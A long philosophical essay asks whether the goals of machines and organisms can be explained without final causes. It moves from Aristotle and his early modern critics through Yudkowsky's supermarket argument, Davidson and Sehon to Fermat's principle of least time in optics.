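# Whether the goals of machines can be explained without final causes

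## Final causes, efficient causes and what is in dispute

A final cause is the end for the sake of which something exists or happens. An efficient cause is what brings a thing or event about, acting before it or at the same time. Suppose someone asks why a thermostat has just switched on the heating. One answer is that the room cooled and a strip of metal bent. Another is that the thermostat did it to keep the room warm. The bending strip is an efficient cause. The second answer is a teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end), which explains something as happening in order to bring about an outcome.

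Philosophers disagree about whether teleological explanations involve anything beyond efficient causes. Reductionists hold that efficient causes can account for every true statement about goals, while their opponents think that such an account leaves something out. Machines are a good test case because their builders can often list every part and what moves it, yet people still describe the machines as trying to do things.

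### Aristotle's four causes

The vocabulary comes from Aristotle, who in the *Physics* took a cause to be an answer to the question "why?" and distinguished four kinds. The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze it is made of, and its formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue. The efficient cause is the source of the change from lump to statue, and the final cause is what the work is for. *Aristotle on Causality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example and points out that, oddly, Aristotle's preferred efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting, with the sculptor included only as the person who has mastered it. The explanation therefore leaves out what this particular sculptor believed or wanted. It still needs the final cause, because making a model, preparing a mould, and melting and pouring the bronze make sense only as steps towards a statue.

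"Cause" has a wider meaning here than in modern English. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), an essay on purpose and cybernetics, most scholars think "explanatory factor" is a better translation. On that reading, Aristotle's remark that hard work causes fitness and fitness causes hard work no longer seems paradoxical, because the work produces the fitness and the fitness is the purpose of the work. He did not think that everything has a final cause. He thought a lunar eclipse has none, because the earth's coming between the sun and the moon fully explains it.

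### Why nature should act for ends

Nobody disputes that sculptors have ends. Aristotle's contested claim is that teeth, roots and spiders' webs are also for something, though no one planned them. He first presents the case against this claim. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water. The corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall for that purpose, just as it does not fall in order to spoil a crop on the threshing floor. The same may be true of teeth. Perhaps the front ones come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity, and merely happen to suit tearing and grinding. On this view, animals whose parts happened to fit together survived and the rest perished, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles supposed of his man-faced oxen.

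Aristotle answers that teeth always or nearly always come up in the useful arrangement, and that coincidences are not so regular. Since he holds that things happen either by coincidence or for an end, he concludes that teeth grow for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as an inference to the best explanation and not as a proof, because it shows only that the opponent has not explained the regular link between how teeth grow and what the animal needs. Even this modest version depends on there being only two options. Past causes alone might produce such a link, and natural selection is the obvious candidate. (The story Aristotle credits to Empedocles includes survival but nothing to make offspring resemble the survivors.) Another difficulty is that Aristotle gives frequent winter rain as an example of what is not coincidence, so by the same rule it would have to be for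 the sake of something.

Aristotle also argues from craft. If nature made houses, he thinks, it would build them in the same order as a builder does, each stage for the sake of the next. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, but he doesn't see this as an objection, because "art does not deliberate" either. If the art of ship-building were in the wood, the wood would turn into ships by nature. His account also allows for mistakes. Pouring out the wrong dose is a mistake only because the doctor was aiming at something, and malformed animals are similarly failures of a process that had an end.

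Aristotle distinguished beds and coats from natural things because a product of craft, as such, has no impulse to change. A machine that carries its own operating instructions is harder to classify. It seems rather like Aristotle's example of wood with the ship-building art inside it, but this leaves open whether the machine could have an intrinsic purpose, one that no designer or user gave it.

### Whether the end must act from the future

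Critics of final causes usually object that an oak cannot make the acorn it grew from sprout, because the oak comes later. Aristotle's defenders reply that he never supposed it could. On his account, a child's growth is started by a parent, who already has the form the child will come to have. The finished state comes last, but its form exists from the start and works through an ordinary efficient cause. Similarly, the sculptor has the art of casting before there is any statue.

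The philosopher Matthew Tugby gives a simpler reply in *Teleology*. He observes that a knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Cutting that never happens cannot act on the present, yet the statement about the knife's function is still true.

Meyer (1992), in *Aristotle, Teleology, and Reduction*, argues that Aristotle's teleology is compatible with material and efficient causes fully determining everything that happens in nature. The opponents he attacks hold that the useful result is an accident, and in his sense of the word a fully determined event can be an accident. For example, a lender and a borrower go to the market on separate business and meet there. Their two errands together guarantee the meeting, but nothing was at work to produce a meeting as such. On Meyer's reading, the opponents denied that the fit between teeth and food had any proper explanation,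 so they were not reductionists, who offer to explain it by lower-level causes. Other scholars, including John Cooper and Allan Gotthelf, think that Aristotle did deny that the powers of matter suffice for the outcome, and the point remains contested. If Meyer is right, a complete list of the material causes of a tooth would not refute Aristotle, because he could accept the list and still ask whether it explains why teeth so regularly suit the animals that have them.

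### The early modern attack

Francis Bacon, in the *New Organon* (1620), accepted the division into four causes but complained that the final cause "rather corrupts than advances the sciences", except for the sciences of human action. He thought final causes have more to do with human nature than with the nature of the universe. *Not Dead Yet* (McDonough, 2020) recounts that he elsewhere compared the search for them in physics to a virgin dedicated to God, who bears nothing. His complaint is about the usefulness of final causes, so someone could accept it and still believe that nature is full of ends.

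René Descartes objected to using final causes because he thought it presumptuous to claim to know God's purposes, and he promised to do without them in his physics.

Baruch Spinoza, in the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677), denied that God or nature acts for a purpose. He argued that people are aware of their desires but not of what causes them, so they explain their own actions by their aims and then explain everything else the same way. When a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, someone who believes in final causes asks why the wind blew just then and why the man was passing, and keeps asking until the only answer left is the will of God, which Spinoza called the sanctuary of ignorance. His most influential objection is that explaining nature by final causes reverses its order, because it treats an effect as a cause.

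In the blog post *Spinoza on final causes* (2009), a defender of final causes replies that this begs the question. Efficient causes must precede their effects, but a final cause was always supposed to come, in a sense, after its effect. Insisting that every genuine cause comes first is therefore just insisting that every genuine cause is efficient. This seems right as a point of logic, but the defender must still explain what mentioning the oak adds to a full account of what produces the acorn, if the oak does not produce it.

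McDonough warns against supposing that the attack on final causes succeeded. Most natural philosophers of the period kept their teleology, and some got results with it. William Harvey asked what the valves in the veins were for. The accepted answer was that they stop blood from sinking into the lower parts of the body, but in a standing person the valves of the jugular vein point downwards. Harvey found that valves throughout the veins let blood move towards the heart and not away from it. He also calculated that, at one dram a beat and over a thousand beats in half an hour, the heart must pump out more blood than the whole body contains, so the same blood must be circulating. This work is a good answer to Bacon, and a fair one to Descartes, because Harvey checked his claims about purpose by dissection and measurement, as he would have checked any others. A reductionist can accept it, since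 a one-way valve is a mechanism and Harvey asked about its purpose to find out how it worked. Gottfried Leibniz went further and defended final causes within physics itself.

Suspicion of final causes had grown stronger by the twentieth century. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who wrote that scientists shunned the word "teleology" because they equated it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", which he called a species of superstition. The essay also cites Bertrand Russell, who distinguished asking what purpose an event served from asking what earlier circumstances caused it. He said experience had shown that only the second question leads to scientific knowledge.

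### Three claims under one name

The sentence "goals need final causes" can express at least three claims, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

It may assert backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one. Aristotle's example of a final cause in human life was a man who walks for the sake of his health. On this reading, the health he will enjoy next spring makes him put on his shoes today. Tugby's point about the knife is enough to dispose of this as a general account of goals. Some walkers fall ill anyway, and their walks call for explanation just as much as the successful ones. (It does not follow that backward causation is impossible, only that having a goal does not require it.)

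The sentence may instead be about the content of a present state, such as a plan or a desire, that represents an outcome which has not happened and may never happen. The walker wants to be healthy next spring. His desire exists now and moves his legs now, and only its content concerns the future. Reductionists generally accept all of this. When people hunt for lost car keys, they have a clear goal, and *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* attributes their success to past experience, not to any future event. It is harder for reductionists to explain how a physical state can be about keys or health at all.

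Irreducible end-directedness is the claim that some law, nature or value refers to an end and cannot be restated without one. On this view nothing acts backwards in time, and no plan or desire is needed. Tugby defends a view of this sort, on which things have real powers here and now, and a power is directed at its exercise whether or not the exercise ever happens. Nagel held the contrary view that talk of functions and goals can in principle be replaced by talk of mechanisms. Tugby illustrates the dispute with an example from the philosopher Edward Feser. The DNA of bears causes them to be large and furry, which also makes them good mascots for football teams. Biologists say that the DNA carries information for the fur and the size, but no one says that it carries information for the mascots. Since both are effects of the DNA, a reductionist has to find something among the efficient causes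 that singles out the fur.

An argument against one of these claims need not count against the others. Spinoza's complaint about the order of cause and effect, even if sound, counts against backward causation but not against Tugby's powers. Finding a desire in the walker shows that his walk needs no future cause, but the same explanation isn't available for a plant's root or a ray of light, which have no desires. If some law of physics could not be stated without mentioning an end point, that would support irreducible end-directedness even if no later event caused an earlier one. The reductionist argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, bases on the example of driving to the supermarket also needs to be considered against each claim separately.

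### What an explanation by efficient causes has to supply

Nearly everyone, perhaps including Aristotle, grants that some chain of efficient causes lies behind every movement. A reductionist must also show that these causes can replace the goal in the explanation, so that one could use them to predict the behaviour, its errors, and what would happen if circumstances changed.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* retells an example from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. A rat has learned its way through a maze to a box of food. If the maze is then flooded and the rat is put in at the entrance, it will swim to the box. Knowing only that the rat was after the food would be enough to predict this, whereas a list of its leg movements on dry runs would not help. To predict it as well, an explanation by efficient causes needs something in the rat that stays the same between running and swimming,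 presumably some trace of where the food is. Such a trace also yields a prediction that the mere mention of a goal does not. If someone secretly moves the food, and no smell reveals its new location, the rat should swim to the empty box. Errors of this kind are worth looking for because they show whether the behaviour follows the animal's present state or the outcome it is supposedly seeking.

The demand about changed circumstances also has an Aristotelian version. Meyer points out that a given set of material conditions may be sufficient for the growth of an animal's teeth without being necessary for it. If other material would have done as well, listing only the material that was present does not explain why teeth of that shape would have grown without it.

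Sommerhoff's rat also suggests a provisional definition of goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that reaches an outcome by different routes and despite disturbances. This requires more than Aristotle's statement that natural things tend towards the same end "if there is no impediment", because the rat reaches the food despite an impediment. The definition does not mention desire, awareness or a designer, so it leaves open which of the three claims, if any, holds of the things that satisfy it. It may well be too broad. Tugby, who uses a similarly broad notion, counts his reader, his snake plants and his thermostats as goal-directed systems, and thinks the water cycle might be one too.

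## A drive to the supermarket and the reductionist argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Three Fallacies of Teleology* (2008) is a useful statement of the reductionist position because it identifies the present causes that should replace the goal. It describes three mistakes. The first is treating a future event as a literal cause of an earlier one. The second is using one's own ability to plan to predict things that do not plan, such as water running downhill. The third is treating a purpose as a property that an object or event has whether or not any agent wants anything.

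The post starts with Aristotle's example of teeth. To say that teeth grow in good order because of the chewing they will later do is to say that a later event causes an earlier one. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether Aristotle meant this, and Aristotle's defenders deny it. Still, the idea has not died out. In *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, Poręba (2024) counts backward causation as one of three ideas mixed together in the concept of teleology.

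### What turns the wheel

Suppose you are driving to the supermarket and make each turn for the sake of getting there. Yudkowsky lists the causes of a turn. You have a representation of yourself arriving at the supermarket and a mental map of the streets. A planning mechanism in your brain searches the map for a route that ends in the arrival you have pictured, and your nerves turn the plan into movements of your hands on the wheel. All of these causes exist before or during the turn, and they include your picture of arriving but not the actual arrival.

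Yudkowsky claims that whenever something seems to happen for the sake of a future end, that end must be "materially represented in the past". This is too broad even for his own example of teeth, because nothing in a child's gums represents chewing. He explains teeth by the effect of past chewing on which ancestors survived, and so on which genes the child has. The supermarket argument therefore applies only to goals that are represented in something.

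Secretly moving the goal, as with the rat's food, also tests explanations of a driver's behavior. Suppose the shop moves overnight from the west side of town to the east, and nobody tells the driver. If her future arrival steered the car, she would turn east at the fork. An explanation from her present state predicts that she will turn west, and go east only after reading the notice on the door of the empty building. People make such mistakes often enough that the experiment is unnecessary. The philosopher Donald Davidson describes one in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. His desire and belief, rather than the place where he will land, explain why he boarded.

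This counts against backward causation, but "She turned west in order to get to the shop" may mean only that she was aiming to get to the shop and thought it was to the west. On that reading, the two explanations both predict that she would turn west.

### Screening off

Yudkowsky's argument that the goal can be left out of the explanation relies on screening off, an idea from probability theory. X screens off Y from Z if, once X is known, Y gives no further information about Z. In symbols, P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | X). Here X is the driver's belief about where the shop is, Y is where it really is, and Z is a turn to the west.

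In an invented set of 1,000 drives, the shop is to the west in half of them. Drivers are right about its location 90% of the time, and 2% of the time they absent-mindedly turn away from where they believe it is.

| Driver believes the shop is | Shop really is | Drives | Turns west | Share turning west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| west | west | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| west | east | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| east | west | 50 | 1 | 2% |
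| east | east | 450 | 9 | 2% |

Someone who knows only where the shop is can predict the turns fairly well. When it is to the west, 442 out of 500 drivers turn west (about 88%), compared with 58 out of 500 (about 12%) when it is to the east. This is why it is convenient to talk as if the destination drew the car towards it. But among drivers who believe that the shop is to the west, 98% turn west wherever it is, so the belief screens off the location, meaning that once we know the belief, the location doesn't help predict the turn.

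The arrival itself is a harder case, because it happens after the turn and is partly an effect of it. A driver who rightly believes that the shop is to the west has a 98% chance of turning west. If we learn that she reached the shop without doubling back, the probability that she turned west rises to practically 100%. So the later event gives information about the earlier one even when we know the belief. Only a present state that fully determined the turn would screen off the arrival completely. If some chance remains, the reductionist has to add that the arrival is evidence of the turn and not a cause of it.

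Probabilities alone are not enough to tell which is which. *Final models* (Compagno, 2023) describes the usual way to find out. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two things vary together, then one causes the other or something else causes both. Ice-cream sales and shark attacks rise together because hot weather brings out both customers and swimmers. To check this, one could give ice cream away all year and see whether attacks increased. This would be an intervention, which sets one thing by hand and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Moving the shop in secret is also an intervention. It breaks the usual link between where the shop is and where drivers think it is, and the drivers still turn toward where they think it is.

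Compagno argues that interventions reintroduce purposes. A scientist who turns a stove on and off at random does so for a reason, and her model of the stove leaves that reason out. The model does omit her reason, but that doesn't show that the shop influences the driver. A fire could force the shop to move without anybody intending a test, and the driver would still turn west.

### What the driver's mind leaves out

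Yudkowsky also writes that someone who knew your exact state of mind could predict your car's trajectory. A commenter on the post rightly objected that the path also depends on events along the way, such as crashes, closed roads and gusts of wind. Two drivers could set out in exactly the same state of mind, and their paths would still differ if a tree fell in front of one of them.

Elsewhere the post says, more carefully, that a model of the complete mechanisms at work in the present is enough to predict the next time step. These mechanisms have to include the wind, the tyres and the tree as well as the driver's brain. Predicting the whole journey would require working out the next state of all these things, then the one after that, and so on. If some of the steps involve chance, the present state gives only probabilities. This more modest claim seems correct for ordinary driving, though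 whether physics itself favours earlier states over later ones is a separate question.

When the fallen tree blocks her street, the driver will take another route, like the rat in the flooded maze. An explanation from present causes can predict her detour only if it includes a planner that can search the map again without that street. For small disturbances such as gusts, a simpler mechanism is enough, since she only has to notice that the car has drifted and steer it back.

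Yudkowsky uses a driver called Mary to explain how people predict other drivers without modelling their neurons. We suppose that she wants to be at the supermarket and that her map and way of planning are like ours. We then plan the trip with our own brain and expect her to follow that plan. The method works because Mary does have a planner, but people can apply it just as easily to things that have none.

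### Water in a puddle

If you try to work out how water on a hillside could get to the bottom, you will probably trace a route down the slope. Yudkowsky argues that you are then using your own planner, which finds paths to a chosen destination. This gives the wrong prediction if there is a hollow on the way. A planner would accept a short climb over the rim to reach the long descent beyond it, but the water stays in the hollow as a puddle. You can make this mistake just by thinking that water runs downhill in order to reach the bottom, even if you don't think it is alive or wants anything.

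Commenters defended Aristotle here too. One complained that calling such explanations anthropomorphic assumes that purposes belong only to minds, which Aristotle denied. Another suggested that the water's end is to flow downhill rather than to reach the bottom, so the puddle is not a failure. This second defence fits the facts, but the end it proposes adds nothing to what we already know from the slope at each point, and we had to watch the water before we could word it.

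The puddle is good evidence against the idea that water flows in order to reach a distant destination. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's further claim that "in order to" is always mentalistic language, and that anyone working on philosophy or artificial intelligence should learn to root it out. William Harvey could ask what the valves in the veins were for without supposing that veins make plans.

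### Purpose as a property of things

Yudkowsky classes the third mistake as a case of the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the thing they are thinking about. The post's main example is a mother who drags her child off a train track because she loves the child. Mothers love their children because ancestors who loved theirs left more descendants. Someone who confuses the two explanations may conclude that her real purpose was to spread her genes. Yudkowsky calls this "teleological capture". The first explains why she acted that day, and the second explains how such motives came to exist, so neither replaces the other.

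The post applies the same diagnosis to a man who decided that the purpose of the universe was to increase entropy (roughly, disorder), because entropy always increases. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who really wanted as much entropy as possible would start collapsing stars into black holes.

These examples expose a confusion, but they do not show that nothing has an intrinsic purpose. Matthew Tugby's view that a power is directed at its own exercise, for instance, does not depend on confusing the mother's motives with her evolutionary history. Yudkowsky does not deny that purposes exist either. A wiki entry he began on the forum LessWrong treats teleology as a fallacy but gives it one sound meaning, the study of things that happen because of their intended results, where the intention already existed in an actual mind. On this account the driver's purpose is her own desire, but what a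 desire is still has to be explained.

### Whether "desire" already mentions the future

The commenter who charged Yudkowsky with assuming that only minds have purposes also made the strongest objection to the post. Yudkowsky claims to have described Mary's drive without directly mentioning the actual future. The commenter replied that the words "desire", "plan" and "prediction" still refer to the future implicitly, because Mary desires to be somewhere later and nobody plans or predicts the past. The commenter argued that this is all the teleology Aristotle wanted, and asked how we could make sense of success or failure without it.

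The usual reply is that Mary's desire, like the walker's desire for health, exists now and can be about an outcome that never occurs. Davidson makes the point more exactly by noting that "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I turned on the light". The want is also not directed at the particular event that may follow, because that event happens at a precise moment and in a particular way, whereas any of indefinitely many actions would have satisfied the want. So the desire sets a condition that many possible events would meet, though perhaps none of them will occur.

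This would answer an objection that the explanation treats a future event as a cause. But the commenter did not believe in backward causation either, and was right that the explanation still depends on what Mary's state is about. A reductionist therefore has to explain the content of that state in terms of efficient causes.

Such an account has to allow for mistakes. When the driver turns west to the empty building, her brain state reliably leads her there, so the account has to explain why that state is a mistaken belief about the shop and not an accurate plan for reaching an empty building. Saying that the state is *meant* to track the shop does not help unless "meant" can be explained without a purpose. The account should also show why content matters to what she does, given that nerves respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to what the signals are about. Yudkowsky's post shows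 where the representation sits in the chain of causes, but it does not attempt either task or show what makes the state a representation.

### Davidson on reasons as causes

The reductionist also assumes that the driver's desire and belief cause the turn. Davidson defended this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, when it was unfashionable among philosophers. Many of them, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that a reason makes an action intelligible by placing it in a pattern, and that causes are irrelevant to this. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, and we understand the gesture once we see it as signalling.

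Davidson agreed that giving the reason redescribes the action, but thought this left something out. The driver may know that he ought to signal and how to do it, yet raise his arm for some other reason. A reason explains the action only if he raised his arm *because* he had that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. According to Davidson, Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that he could get one there together caused him to go. Philosophers call the demand for some other account of the difference between having a reason and acting on it "Davidson's Challenge".

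Melden objected that an intention to signal cannot cause the signalling, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect and nobody can signal intentionally without intending to. Davidson replied that Melden had confused events with descriptions of them. A sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

Davidson, however, only partly supports Yudkowsky. He denied that generalisations linking reasons to actions could ever be refined into laws that predict accurately. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, a law presumably connects the two events, but it is not a law about things reported on page 5. Similarly, the laws that connect reasons to actions may be neurological or physical and make no reference to wanting or believing. In *Intentional Action, Deviance,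 and Causation*, Barry (2009) therefore separates the claim that reasons cause actions from the claim that teleological notions reduce to non-teleological ones, and notes that Davidson could hold the first without the second.

### Deviant causal chains

A reason can cause a person's movement without the person acting for that reason, as Davidson himself pointed out. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he did not let go intentionally. The same could happen at the fork. The driver is so anxious to reach the shop that her hands jerk on the wheel, and the car swerves west, which happens to be the right way. Her desire caused the swerve, but she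 did not swerve in order to get to the shop.

These are deviant causal chains, in which the right mental states cause the right result in the wrong way. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes others' proposals, on which the intention must cause the movement immediately, keep guiding it while it happens, or leave it sensitive to circumstances. The sensitivity test gives the right result for the climber, because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier or if a latch had fastened it to his hips. It also gives the right result for the swerve, provided that her hands would have jerked west even if her map had put the shop to the east, whereas in a proper turn a different map would have produced a different movement.

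The test mentions only present states and what they would bring about, so a reductionist can use it. Philosophers who reject the causal view have found counterexamples to the proposals so far and take these failures as a sign that no repair will work. Barry replies that their own accounts face the same problem. Andy, a terrible basketball player who thinks he is good, throws the ball wildly, intending to score with that very throw. An onlooker falls over laughing and accidentally hits the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy's goal was to score, and the movement he made with that goal did lead to a score, but he did not score intentionally. An account that mentions only goals and intentions therefore also needs a clause requiring that the movement lead to the goal in the right way.

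In another of Barry's cases, which matters less here, a hypnotist makes a woman want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets will do it, and she buys them. Barry judges that she does not act intentionally, but her behaviour plainly has a goal, wherever that goal came from. A theory of goals has to distinguish the turn from the swerve, but it doesn't have to explain what makes an action fully one's own.

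### Sehon on explanation without causes

The philosopher Scott Sehon (2005) argues in *Teleological Realism* that common-sense explanations of behaviour are teleological, not causal. They explain behaviour by the state of affairs at which it was directed. If Joan went to the kitchen to get a glass of wine, that purpose explains why she went, and the explanation need not include any earlier mental state.

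Sehon's account still takes people's beliefs into consideration. *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon, 2008) describes a girl named Josephine who runs upstairs to get her shoes. If she had believed they were in the kitchen, she would have gone there. On this account, we choose among possible goals by looking for the theory that makes the person most rational, both in what she does and in what she would have done if things had been slightly different. Her actions should suit her goals, given what she believes, and the goals should be of some value to her. Blushing fails the test, since people would blush in the same circumstances even if it served no purpose of theirs. In the case of the moved shop, the method correctly predicts that the driver will turn west, so the experiment that refutes backward causation does not refute Sehon's view.

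Sehon's answer to Davidson's Challenge also relies on what would have happened in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, she ate it for her health. A causal theorist can accept this and ask what makes it true. The obvious answer is something in Mary, such as a concern for her health that was active when she picked up the fork. Sehon holds instead that facts about what she would have done rest on the teleological structure of action, and that this structure has no further basis in causes.

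In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland doubts that reasons always point to a goal. Someone who waves back at a friend is responding to the wave and need not be trying to bring anything about. Stoutland also quotes Sehon's admission that, on this theory, the fact that people reliably act in ways that suit their goals is a "brute, irreducible fact with no further explanation".

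This seems to be the view's weakest point. Sara Worley, reviewing *Teleological Realism*, objects with the example of a chess-playing computer. We can say that a program is trying to control the centre of the board if that makes best sense of its moves, much as we would for a human player. Sehon grants that such talk works for the computer because people programmed it appropriately. Worley sees no reason why there should not be a comparable explanation for human brains, since it can hardly be a coincidence that they produce behaviour we can interpret in this way. Her argument requires only that the success of talk about goals have an explanation, not that such talk reduce to physics. In the driver's case, the map and the planner would supply much of that explanation.

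Sehon agrees more with the reductionists about simple machines than about people. Stoutland reports that Sehon thinks causal explanations can replace teleological ones for a heat-seeking missile, and that a wasp's behaviour can also be explained without irreducible purposes. Sehon counts cats as agents because their behaviour is rich enough to suggest a complex set of goals that matter to them. A machine with behaviour as varied as a cat's would make this boundary hard to defend, because its builders might be able to explain why talk of goals worked for it too.

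## The law of least time and its defenders from Fermat to Euler

A ray of light has no map or planner, yet one law of optics identifies its route by where it ends up. Light bends when it passes at a slant from air into water, which is why a straight stick looks broken where it enters a pond. In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat explained this bending, called refraction, by the principle that light travels between two points along the route that takes the least time.

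### Fermat's principle and the sine law

The idea was partly old. Hero of Alexandria had derived the law of reflection, that light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrives, by assuming that light takes the shortest route by way of the mirror. McDonough (2009) explains in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* that distance alone cannot account for refraction, because the shortest route from air into water is a straight line. The eleventh-century scholar Ibn al-Haytham suggested that light bends because it follows the easiest and quickest way. According to Rashed (2019), in *Fermat et le principe du moindre temps*, Fermat was the first to give this principle a mathematical form.

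Suppose that A is 1 m above the surface of some water, that B is 1 m below the surface and 2 m across from A, and that light is 4/3 times slower in water than in air. If the light crosses the surface x metres along from the point directly beneath A, the journey takes

T(x) = √(1 + x²)/v₁ + √(1 + (2 − x)²)/v₂,

where v₁ is the speed of light in air and v₂ its speed in water. At the quickest crossing point, a tiny change in x makes no difference to the time, so the derivative of T is zero. This gives

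x/(v₁√(1 + x²)) = (2 − x)/(v₂√(1 + (2 − x)²)).

On the left, x/√(1 + x²) is the sine of the angle θ₁ between the vertical and the ray in the air. The matching fraction on the right is the sine of the angle θ₂ in the water. So sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = v₁/v₂, which here is 4/3. This ratio is the same for every ray that passes between the same two materials, which is the sine law of refraction.

| Route | Crosses the surface at | Distance in air | Distance in water | Time |
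|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 m | 1.41 m | 1.41 m | 11.01 ns |
| Quickest | 1.27 m | 1.62 m | 1.24 m | 10.90 ns |
| Further along | 1.50 m | 1.80 m | 1.12 m | 10.99 ns |

The quickest route is about 3 cm longer than the straight line, but it replaces 18 cm of slow travel in water with 20 cm of faster travel in air.

Fermat announced his result in *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, a letter of 1 January 1662 to the physician Marin Cureau de la Chambre, who had doubted that a bent route could ever be shorter. In Fermat's example, light passes twice as easily through the upper material. The straight route takes 15 units of time, and a bent one takes less than 14¾.

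Finding the quickest route was much harder without calculus, and Fermat admitted putting the work off, partly out of laziness. René Descartes had already published the sine law in 1637, with a proof that Fermat thought worthless. Fermat therefore expected his own principle to give a different ratio, perhaps one so close to Descartes's that no observer could tell them apart. When it gave exactly the same ratio, he was so astonished that he repeated the algebra several times. The agreement is good evidence for the principle, since Fermat plainly had not adjusted it to reach the accepted answer.

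### Why the route seems to depend on its end

If we move B another metre across, the quickest crossing point shifts from 1.27 m to about 2.08 m, and light from A must set out at 64 degrees from the vertical instead of 52. It is as if the light, before leaving A, took account of where it was going and how slowly it would travel in the water.

McDonough finds two reasons why people at the time agreed that such an explanation involved a final cause. The explanation accounts for an earlier event, the crossing, by its outcome, and the route changes with circumstances in just the way needed to keep it the easiest one. McDonough compares this with a bear that swats at a beehive to get honey. If something blocked its way, the bear would go around it or climb a tree.

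The resemblance weakens when we follow a single ray. A lamp at A sends out light in all directions. The ray that leaves at 52 degrees bends at the surface according to the sine law and reaches the first position of B, while the ray that leaves at 64 degrees reaches the second. Once we know a ray's starting direction, we don't need the position of B to predict where the ray will cross the surface. If someone moved a light detector away from B while the light was travelling, the light would still arrive at B, just as the rat swims to the empty box.

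Light also doesn't find a way round obstacles as the bear does. If we stick a strip of black tape on the surface around the 1.27 m mark, almost no light from A reaches B, although many slightly slower routes remain open. So the ray does not meet the provisional definition of goal-directed behaviour, which requires reaching the outcome despite disturbances. The lamp sends out many rays, and the route depends on B only because we picked the ray that arrives there.

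### Clerselier's objection and Descartes's moving balls

Descartes's follower Claude Clerselier raised a similar difficulty within months. In *Clerselier a Fermat*, a letter of 6 May 1662, he called Fermat's principle "moral" and not physical, and said it could not cause anything in nature. He argued that forces, not time, move bodies. Nature, he said, acts without foresight or choice, so treating the principle as a cause would mean supposing that nature has knowledge.

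Clerselier's best argument concerns a ray that has just reached the surface of the water. Light would take the same time to reach any point in the water at a given distance from there, so saving time would not favour one direction over another. To head for the right point, Clerselier wrote, the ray would have to remember where it had started and that it had orders to find the quickest way from there. This is a strong objection to treating least time as the cause of the ray's turning, because that cause has to act at the surface. His complaint that nature would hesitate between the shortest route and the quickest one is weaker, since Fermat had said which of the two he meant.

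Clerselier preferred Descartes's explanation, which compared light to a tennis ball struck through a thin sheet of cloth. Descartes divided the ball's motion into a part along the surface and a part straight down. He argued that the surface changes only the downward part. The speed along the surface therefore stays the same, which gives v₁ sin θ₁ = v₂ sin θ₂, so sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = v₂/v₁. This ratio is also constant, but with the speeds inverted. Since light bends towards the vertical when it enters water, Descartes had to conclude that it travels faster in water than in air.

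Critics used the motion of real balls against both Fermat and Descartes. A ball thrown at a slant into water turns away from the vertical, and Clerselier asked why light should obey Fermat's principle if balls do not. Gottfried Leibniz later objected to Descartes's account that a ball rolling across a strip of woollen cloth on a table does not regain its speed on the far side, whereas light passing through a pane of glass comes out in its original direction.

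In the mid-nineteenth century, Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water, as Fermat had held and Descartes had denied. But Clerselier's main objection did not depend on the speeds. He objected that Fermat had given no cause that acts where the ray bends. The wave theory of light later provided one that fits the measured speeds.

### A mirror in which light takes the longest route

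Light does not always take the quickest route, as a curved mirror shows. Suppose two points, A and B, lie on a diameter of a circular mirror of radius 1 that reflects on the inside, each 0.5 from the centre and on opposite sides of it. The direct route from A to B has length 1, but the relevant routes here are those that reflect off the mirror. Light can take one of length 2.236, which reflects at a point equidistant from A and B, where the two halves of the route make equal angles with the mirror.

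A route that touches the mirror φ degrees round from that midpoint has length √(1.25 + sin φ) + √(1.25 − sin φ). At 30 degrees this is 2.189, which is shorter and therefore quicker, because the light stays in air throughout. The route light takes is therefore longer than all its neighbours. Like a shortest route, it is stationary, meaning that a small change of path leaves its length unchanged to first order. Moving the reflection point by 1 degree shortens the route by only about 0.00005, and moving it by 10 degrees shortens it by about a hundred times as much.

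Fermat knew that light reflected from a curved mirror does not always take the shortest route. He dealt with these cases by replacing the curved mirror with an imaginary flat one that touches it at the reflection point, because the real route is the shortest one that reflects off the flat mirror. The Cartesians thought this was an excuse, and their complaint has some merit. Silvestri (2017) points out in *The Easiest and the Most Determined* that the curved surface determines which routes are possible, so Fermat was comparing the real route with routes that light could not take.

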